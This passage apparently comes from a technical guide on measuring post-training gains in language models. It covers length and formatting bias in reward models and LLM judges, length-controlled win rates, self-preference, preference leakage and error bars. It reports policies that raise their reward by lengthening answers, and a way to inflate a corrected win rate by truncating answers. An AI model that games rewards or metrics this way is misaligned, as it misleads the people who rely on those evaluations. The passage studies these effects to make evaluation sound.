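| Stack | 203 to 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the extra reward came from longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, partly because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

On WebGPT and Stack, the two models' lengths barely overlapped, so the comparison used few answers. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated it with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. The shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so the pattern held. These are shares of the reward model's score, so a low share shows that the policy earned its reward through length, but not whether a careful reader would have found the longer answers better.

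The reward models exaggerated a mild preference for longer answers in the data. On WebGPT, the preferred answer was the longer one in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly fell, and the resulting policy won only 44% of comparisons against standard PPO.

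### Estimating the win rate at equal length

Bands become unreliable when few answers fall into one of them. A regression uses every answer, but needs an assumption about how length affects the judge. The length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues is the best-known example. It starts from the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. Log-odds can take any value, so separate influences can simply add up:

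$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{sd}}\right)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}$$

As before, $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the reference model, and $z_m$ and $z_b$ their answers to prompt $x$.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model, whatever the prompt or length. The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation (sd) of such differences. The tanh function then limits the result to between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects this model's chances of winning. In the prompt term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the reference model, and $\psi_m-\psi_b$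 is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

All three terms change sign when the two models swap places and are zero when a model faces itself, so the predictions keep the symmetry of the ordinary win rate. To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term. They convert the remaining log-odds back into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$ and average over prompts:

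$$\text{win rate}^{\text{LC}}(m,b)=100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.5, $\phi$ is 0.6 and the prompt term is zero. The predicted chance of winning is 38% for an answer as long as the reference model's, 49% for one that is one standard deviation longer, and 52% for one that is two standard deviations longer. The first standard deviation of extra length therefore adds 11 percentage points, and the second adds only 3.

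Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, using all models on the leaderboard together. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change older scores.

The correction raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate with concise answers from 22.9% to 41.9% and lowered its win rate with detailed answers from 64.3% to 51.6%. Mixtral 8x7B's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.7, but Claude 2.1's fell only from 15.2 to 12.1. The regression may have missed some of the judge's bias in Claude's case, or Claude's concise answers may really have been worse.

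Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap p-value was about 0.07, just above the usual 5% threshold. Rankings changed noticeably. One version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the reference model's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by cutting bad answers down to a few characters. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a much higher win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. They now penalize large values of $\phi$, which lowers the corrected rate to 12.2%. A simple alternative, averaging the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the reference model's, was far easier to exploit, with a gain of 40.8 points.

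The corrected win rate estimates a controlled direct effect, and the estimate depends on several assumptions. The formula assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whether the answers are short or long. But Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that reward model scores rose steeply with length among short answers, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. An LLM judge may behave similarly. The regression also needs answers near the reference model's length. If L makes nearly every answer much longer, the equal-length figure is an extrapolation. And if some kinds of prompt both call for long answers and suit the tested model, the regression can attribute part of the model's real strength to length.

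*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) still uses this method, adding a relative-length term to a Bradley-Terry model of whole-model strength. On a set of hard prompts, the adjustment lowered the score of the paper's length-control method from 20.4 to 17.3, only slightly above the 16.6 for a policy trained on quality alone, whose answers were substantially longer.

### Matching the reference or rewriting the answer

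Researchers can give the judge answers of similar length instead of adjusting for length afterwards. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, in which GPT-4 writes five reference answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the reference answer from the same band.

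They used it to measure how much DPO improved the Tülu 2 models, whose answers it lengthened by about 80 words:

| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% |
| 13 billion | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% |
| 70 billion | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% |

Most of DPO's gain remained when the lengths roughly matched, a much larger share than Singhal and colleagues found for reward scores. Both results can hold because the models, data and measures differ. The length matching is also loose, since a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one in the same band.

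Hu and colleagues also collected human votes on GPT-4's answers under three prompts. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and one for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical:

| Prompt | Human votes, usual reference | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
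| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

They conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it is far from the human votes in the first column of figures. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people voted on answers of different lengths, while the regression estimates the result at equal length. The votes with length-matched references are a better comparison, and the gaps there are smaller, at 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The largest gap matters most for attribution, because people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers even when the reference answers were about as long, yet the regression showed no advantage for them.

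Content can still vary when references are matched. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, rewrote the answers themselves to vary length and content separately. For the content-fixed pairs, a language model changed an answer's length by adding or removing filler, repetition and wordy phrasing while keeping the meaning. For the length-fixed pairs, it made the content worse, for instance by removing or replacing details, while keeping the length about the same. A classifier then checked whether the meaning was preserved in the content-fixed pairs and changed in the length-fixed pairs.

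Rewriting answers to change their length but not their content tests whether length alone changes a verdict. Kim and colleagues called a preference length-biased if it reversed in more than half of these rewrites. By that definition, 47% of a small reward model's preferences were biased. The researchers selected only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so this figure is not an estimate for preference data in general.

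They then trained a reward model on both kinds of pair and used it for PPO. Compared with PPO on the original reward model, average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118, while the raw win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6% and the length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The rise in the raw win rate is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a length adjustment.

There is weaker evidence that the new reward model learned to judge content. In Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred the much shorter answer, the original reward model chose the same answer 24.9% of the time and the new one 49.3%, which is about chance. The new model also scored close to chance, 50.6%, on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Kim and colleagues seem to have removed a harmful preference for long answers without adding much ability to recognize good ones.

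A lab can use AdapAlpaca to test whether its new pipeline produces better answers than the old one at a given length. It can use content-fixed rewrites to test whether its judge would have reached a different verdict if the same content had taken more or fewer words.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also ran a control similar to the random rewards in the previous section. They replaced the learned reward with one that depends only on the number of tokens:

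$$R^*(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{T}-1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer has exactly $T$ tokens. They set $T$ to 156 on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. As a further comparison, they sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, compared each system with the ordinary SFT model on 500 prompts. Average lengths in tokens are in parentheses:

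| System | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
| Length-only reward without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. A win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of the differences between them is meaningful. As far as these annotators could tell, the learned reward models did almost nothing beyond making responses longer.

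Length alone does not explain the annotators' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers were longer than the length-trained model's answers but won less often (48% against 56% on WebGPT, and 52% against 64% on RLCD). Training on length must therefore have changed the answers in some other way that the annotators liked.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible. Repetition and rambling would take the policy far from the SFT model, so writing fuller descriptions may be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. The results without the penalty fit this explanation, since answers were longer on WebGPT and RLCD but won less often. Another possible reason is that the longest of eight random samples often wanders off the subject. On Stack, where all the answers were near the length limit, every system scored about the same.

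The lab in the running example could run a similar control by relabeling D so that the longer answer in each pair is always preferred. If training with L on the relabeled pairs produced most of the gain, the lab could not attribute that gain to the real preferences. It also could not dismiss the whole gain as padding, because training on length may have improved the answers too.

These results come from 2023, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated annotators may have favored length. Newer judges vary in how much they favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini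 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In 25 other pairs, where the shorter answer had been cut off, all five models chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, seem to contradict this. They tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, on MT-Bench and found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length (at most about 0.01, and 0.0025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro). But ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so the correlation can miss a bias toward padding if the longer answers are often worse. Soumik's sample is small, but it is the more direct test because the answers in each pair are meant to have the same content. A lab can test its own judge in the same way by making padded copies of its own answers.

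Some newer reward models are biased towards concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models chose correct solutions over incorrect ones on school mathematics problems. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. For the newer Skywork-Qwen-8B, the figures were 71.0% and 84.9%. A standard correction that assumes a bias towards long answers would worsen a bias towards concise ones.

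Training can still exploit a reward for length. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward built from explicit features, with a positive weight on length. When the researchers kept that reward fixed during training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When they kept refitting it to the policy's latest answers, the average stayed near 648.

### When the extra length is worth having

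The band calculation shows that 4.4 of L's 6 points came with longer answers. Subtracting those 4.4 points is right if the lab wants to know whether L helps at a fixed length, or if the extra words are padding. It is wrong if the lab wants to know how much better L makes the answers and the extra words contain something the reader needed, such as the deadline in the earlier tax-form example.

Singhal and colleagues print two examples in which PPO made the answer longer, but only the first answer clearly improved. Asked what a strong magnet can separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups, while the PPO model chose iron nails and aluminum nails and explained its choice at length. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model gave a one-sentence explanation. The PPO model gave nearly the same explanation, then added several sentences about comfort, safety and medical conditions.

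Judges don't reward every kind of length. When Hu and colleagues pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times, the repeated version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the single copy. They argue that length raises the win rate mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what models leave out when told that a user prefers short answers. The median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers fell from 478 words to 84. The share of decision-critical facts they included fell from 88% to 70%, and the share of optional facts from 45% to 23%. Shortening the answers removed both important and dispensable facts, and word count doesn't distinguish between them.

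Most of this evidence comes from chat models. In reasoning tasks, length can be how the model reaches the right answer. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, found that reward rose with the logarithm of output length even before any length penalty was subtracted. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the benchmark CL-bench from 22.8 to 24.6 while its reasoning and answers grew much longer. With a penalty on long reasoning, the score was 20.9, below the starting point. The penalty may have disrupted training in other ways, but subtracting the effect of length from the original gain would clearly have been a mistake. (Length penalties can also change other traits, as a later section explains.)

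The lab can test whether its 4.4 points came from added content or extra words. An editor condenses each answer from the policy trained with D and L to the length of the D-only policy's answer to the same prompt, keeping every useful fact. Subject experts check that nothing important is missing, and the judge compares the condensed answers with the reference model's. If the win rate stays near 42%, the judge was rewarding the added content, and the lab should not subtract the 4.4 points. If it falls to about 37.6%, the rate expected from the new policy's win rates in each length band with the old mix of lengths, the judge was rewarding the extra words. If the editor cannot reach the old length without dropping facts that readers need, at least some of the extra length was useful.

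## Checking whether the judge favours the new model

A judge can prefer the new pipeline's answers for reasons other than length or quality. In the running example, training on D with the old DPO loss raises the win rate from 30% to 36%. If the judge belongs to the same model family as the model that generated D, part of the 6-point gain may come from the judge favouring that family's writing style, which the policy has partly learned from D.

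The harm from a judge's bias depends on whether the bias consistently favours one pipeline. If a judge tends to pick whichever answer comes first, randomising the order spreads the advantage over both pipelines and leaves only noise. But a bias towards bullet points will make any component that produces more of them look better, and a bias towards text from the judge's own model family will do the same for data or feedback from that family.

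### Answer order

Even as noise, answer order can hide part of a real gain. Suppose a judge follows the order on a share $p$ of prompts, whatever the answers contain, and the lab judges each prompt both ways round and counts contradictory verdicts as ties. If $w$ is the win rate on the other prompts, in percent, the lab observes

$$w_{\text{obs}} = (1-p)\,w + 50p$$

With $p = 0.5$, win rates of 30% and 36% become 40% and 43%, and a 6-point gain shrinks to 3.

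*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random inconsistency alone can't raise that rate above 50%, because a judge that picks a given answer with probability $q$ in either order reverses its verdict with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.5. The Gemma judge reversed 78.8% of its verdicts, so it must often have chosen by position.

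Some newer judges do better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its verdicts. Under the assumptions above, that would shrink a 6-point gain to 5.1 points. Soumik found almost no preference for either position (at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1), but each pair in that test contained two identical answers, so a judge could call a tie.

### Style and formatting

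Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked four judges to compare answers on Arena-Hard overall and on five separate criteria. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the tested models, the scores on each criterion correlated with the overall scores as follows, averaged over the judges:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
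|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These figures don't prove that style decided the verdicts. Each judge gave its style verdict and its overall verdict in the same reply, so a good general impression could have raised both. Editing the answers is a better test. The researchers took the answers of their top-scoring model, changed one trait at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again:

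| Edit | Loss of score | What a score of 40 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% | 36.8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 34.8 |
| As concise as possible | 63% | 14.8 |
| Sarcastic and rude | 96% | 1.6 |

The judge lowered scores far more for a bad tone than for a factual error, but the tone edit was also larger. It made the whole answer sarcastic, while the factual edit changed a single claim. In the published example, one line of a long answer advised against normalizing data instead of recommending it. The researchers also instructed the rewriting model to cut helpful tips from the concise version, so some of the 63% may reflect lost content. Arena-Hard judges normally write their own answer first, but the researchers told this judge not to, which may have made errors harder to catch.

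GPT-4o mini is an old, small judge, but some later models also have strong formatting biases. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (with headings, lists and bold type) and one in plain prose. The bias score for markdown over prose was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and only +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73% of the time.

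A component that adds headings and lists could raise the win rate without improving the content. To check for this, the lab can count the headings and lists in the answers from its four runs, then convert every answer to plain prose and judge them all again. If D's gain falls from 6 points to 2, most of the gain came from formatting, although clear headings can also help a reader.

Tests with known answers can show whether a judge's preference has any counterpart in accuracy. Feuer and colleagues combined 19 such benchmarks and measured how much DPO changed three Llama 3 8B models, each trained on different SFT data:

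| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| Tulu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The judged score on Arena-Hard rose every time, while world knowledge fell every time and the changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. DPO may still have improved things these benchmarks don't cover, such as the clarity of advice. But the Arena-Hard scores alone would not show that DPO had made the models more knowledgeable.

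### Judges that favor their own family

A judge may score its own answers higher because it favours them or because they are better, and it is hard to tell which. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent judges gave to their own answers and to others'. The raw difference ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with GPT-5.5 at +0.86 and Claude Opus 4.7 at +0.51. The paper reports that this apparent self-preference disappeared when it controlled for confounders.

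One remedy is to hold the answers fixed and change the judge. Awuni and colleagues had each of their four model families judge answers from all four. Qwen's answers had a win rate of 62.0% with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's answers had 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the other three. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing families under a single judge hides this, because Qwen's answers were stronger. The Qwen judge gave the other families' answers 46.0% on average, which makes it look heavily biased, while the Yi judge gave the others 50.1%, which makes it look fair.

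All four families showed this favoritism, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaged 6.7. It did not shrink when the researchers controlled for quality using blind human verdicts. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the judges assigned about twice as much probability, on average, to each token of text from their own family as to each token from the others.

Self-preference in current models depends heavily on the judge and on how it is measured. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers and found self-preference in every judge, most of all in two GPT models. One of those models, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. A lab should therefore test its own judge instead of relying on a published figure.

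### Preference leakage

In the running example, the judge is scoring a policy that learned from a related model's data, rather than scoring its own answers or those of a closely related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both data generators and judges. Each generator answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, separately on each set of answers, which produced three "students" per base model. The judges then compared the students in pairs.

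Let $\text{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$, and let $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ be the mean of $\text{WR}(i,i)$ and $\text{WR}(i,j)$. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)}+\frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of its comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judged, but 36.8% when Gemini judged. The average of the two is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% above it. Gemini's student won 63.2% when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o judged. The average of these is 54.05%, and 63.2% is 16.9% above it. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

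When the two students are fairly evenly matched, the score is close to the gap between the judges in percentage points, here 18.3. The score doesn't show how much of the bias comes from each judge. GPT-4o and Gemini might each favor their own student by about 9 points, or one judge might be fair and the other responsible for the whole gap.

| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
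|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Li, Sun and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage when paired, even though each was comparing its own student with the other's. On 100 AlpacaEval questions that people also judged, Gemini showed the most favoritism and Llama the least. These results are strong evidence that Gemini favors its own students, but much weaker evidence that judges in general do.

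The score also depended on how closely the judge and the generator were related. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it averaged 23.6% when the generator and judge were the same model, 8.9% when they were close versions, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and 2.8% when the judges came from older series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When a new generator was trained on the judge's answers and the student was then trained on the new generator's answers, the score was still about 20%. A lab can therefore have a leakage problem even if it uses no data directly from the judge.

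The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the generator only chose between stored answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO. The lab in the running example also uses DPO, so it might expect a small effect if the model related to the judge only labelled the pairs in D. The effect could be larger if that model also wrote the answers.

Some of the leakage seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were poor at recognizing their students' answers, but a small classifier picked the correct author from the three students 82.4% of the time.

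Newer models may behave differently. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small models as dental hygiene coaches and used Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. Training on more Claude-generated data did not consistently make the Claude judge more favourable relative to the GPT judge. But even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples, so the experiment could have missed a bias that was already present at that size.

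Feedback during training can have the same effect as training data. If the judge or a related model scored the policy's answers during training, the policy was trained to satisfy the judge or a model like it. A later section describes an AI-feedback study that used the same model as critic and evaluator. Writing the test material can also give a model an advantage. *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark that ranks models by their skill as judges, used GPT-5.5 to generate its test conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third.

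### Why agreement between judges can mislead

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each overrate D's answers by 3 points because of the formatting, their average score will also be 3 points too high.

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score writing from 32 models. All three gave more than 9 out of 10 to a pitch for a tutoring company in China, although the government had banned that kind of business in 2021. When the judges had to recall relevant facts and write their own scoring criteria first, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1's to 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

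The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. The models ranged from raw base models to reasoning models, so the agreement on rankings mostly shows that the judges can tell very different models apart. A lab comparing two similar policies needs judges that can detect smaller differences.

Much of the agreement also came from the scoring form. When each judge wrote its own criteria, the correlation averaged 0.24, and giving them all the same five headings raised it to 0.62. The shared verdicts may still have been right, since judges who score different things will naturally disagree. Song and colleagues had no human labels to check which scores were more accurate.

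Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, did have human labels, 100 for each item. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Judging answers to open questions is a different task, but nine judges were also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, which asks for preferences between answers. A second judge is therefore useful mainly because it is unrelated to the training data, and a third or fourth with the same tastes adds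 little.

### Five checks on a judged gain

1. Score the stored answers again with an unrelated judge. Neither the judge nor a close relative should have written, labeled or scored anything in either pipeline's training. The old pipeline matters too, since a judge related to its data would favor the baseline.

2. Try several judge prompts. Feuer and colleagues found that the judge's instructions and the choice of reference model affected Arena-Hard results more than the other design choices they tested. Asking for fairness isn't enough. Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly favored a related model than wrongly rejected it, and a warning against self-preference left that gap almost unchanged, at 18.3 points instead of 17.8. Correcting the verdicts with the help of a separate labeled sample cut it to 7.3.

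3. Edit answers one trait at a time, including some edits that should change the verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of edits that left the meaning intact, as they should. But they changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the correct verdict, for instance by turning a cautious claim into a confident one. A judge that ignores formatting may also be ignoring the content.

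4. Have people label a sample without knowing which pipeline wrote which answer. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that two common safety judges differed by up to 24% across models with the same base, and recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new method. The labelers should check facts, since Chen, Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench from surface features alone.

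5. Run a test with known answers wherever the claim allows one. If the lab says that D makes answers more accurate, it should measure accuracy. If D is meant to improve the tone of condolence letters, no such test exists, and the human sample matters more.

### Scoring D with an unrelated judge

The lab now gives the stored answers from the two runs with the old DPO loss to an unrelated judge:

| Judge | Old dataset | D | Gain |
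|---|---|---|---|
| Related to D's generator | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Unrelated | 31% | 34% | 3 points |

D raises the score with both judges, which is some evidence that its gain isn't only favoritism. The lab can report that D adds 6 points with one judge and 3 with the other, and name both judges. It can't yet conclude that D's true effect is 3 points or that preference leakage accounts for the other 3.

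The unrelated judge may be missing real improvements, such as a corrected fact. Answer order probably doesn't explain the smaller gain, because if the judge had followed order often enough to halve the gain, the win rates would have been 40% and 43%. The true effect could be smaller than 3 points if both judges score D higher for its formatting. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since 3 points is only about 24 wins out of 805.

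To test for leakage, the lab can have a relative of the second judge generate a new dataset, D′, from the same prompts, and train another policy on it. If the first judge reports a gain of 3 points from D′ and the second reports 6, each judge favours its own relative's data. If the first judge still reports the larger gain, with 6 points against the second's 3, the relationship between judge and generator isn't the cause, because the first judge reports larger gains for both datasets.

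Even clear evidence of leakage would not show whether D adds 3 points, 6 or something in between. To find out, the lab needs subject experts to review every prompt on which the two judges disagree about whether D improved the answer. The experts should compare the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which. If they mostly agree with the unrelated judge, the lab should treat 3 points as the better estimate. If they mostly agree with the related judge, the unrelated one was missing real improvements.

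The lab should also rescore the two runs that used L, which requires no new training. If L makes the policy follow D more closely, it may also make the answers more like those of D's generator. The related judge would then give the combination of D and L a higher score for that resemblance, and this bias would account for part of the 5-point interaction between them.

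## Telling a gain from chance

In the running example, an unrelated judge credited D with a gain of only 3 points. A gain that small might not appear again if the lab repeated the work. Four things could come out differently:

| Source of variation | What would change | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Another 805 prompts of the same kind might suit one policy better | Apply a formula to the scores on individual prompts |
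| Sampled answers | The same policy would write other answers to the same prompts | Evaluate the same policy several times |
| Training seed | The same recipe would produce a slightly different policy | Train again with other seeds |
| Choice of checkpoint or variant | Another candidate might have come out on top | Score the winner on prompts that played no part in choosing it |

Repeating the evaluation measures only the variation in sampled answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and never change their answers. Every repeat produces the same two scores. The order could easily reverse on another 100 questions, because a score near 50 has a standard error of 5.

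### The error of a single win rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score over all questions of the same kind. If a model answers *n* independent questions once each and gets a share *p* of them right, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured score. If a model scores 50% on the 30 questions of AIME, the standard error is 9.1 points and the interval runs from 32% to 68%.

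For the running example, assume that each of the 805 verdicts is a win or a loss. The policy trained on D alone wins 36% and the policy trained on D with L wins 42%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. AlpacaEval's own software gives errors of this size. For a DPO model that won 16.77% of its comparisons in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), the software reported a standard error of 1.32 points, the same value the formula gives.

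The error of a difference is larger, because both scores can be off. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the simple version for two separately measured scores:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

This error is 2.4 points. L's gain of 6 points is 2.5 times its error, with an interval from 1.2 to 10.8, so it can be distinguished from noise. The 1.6 points that remained at equal length are only 0.7 times the error. The interaction between D and L combines four win rates, so its error is 3.3 points, and the estimate of 5 points can't be distinguished from noise either.

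These formulas assume that the questions are independent. When several questions concern the same passage or are translations of the same problem, a model tends to get them right or wrong together. On the reading test DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating every question as independent and 1.34 after accounting for the shared passages.

### Comparing policies on the same prompts

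The figure of 2.4 points ignores the fact that both policies answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for both and others are hard for both. Suppose the policy trained on D alone won 290 comparisons and the policy trained with L won 338. L turned 120 losses into wins and 72 wins into losses, and the other 613 verdicts stayed the same. Those 613 prompts contribute nothing to the difference between the policies. With *b* losses turned into wins and *c* wins turned into losses, the paired standard error is

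$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{805}\sqrt{192-\frac{48^2}{805}} = 1.7 \text{ points}$$

L's 6-point effect is now 3.5 times its standard error. The 1.6-point difference at equal length is still less than one standard error from zero. If pairing reduces the error as much on the old dataset, the interaction's standard error falls to about 2.4 points, and the interaction is just over twice that.

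How much pairing reduces the error depends on how strongly the two policies' results correlate across prompts, which is about 0.5 here. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired error of a difference is usually close to the error of a single score. Readers can use this rule to quickly check papers that report only averages, but the data came from tests with right answers, so the rule may not hold for judged win rates.

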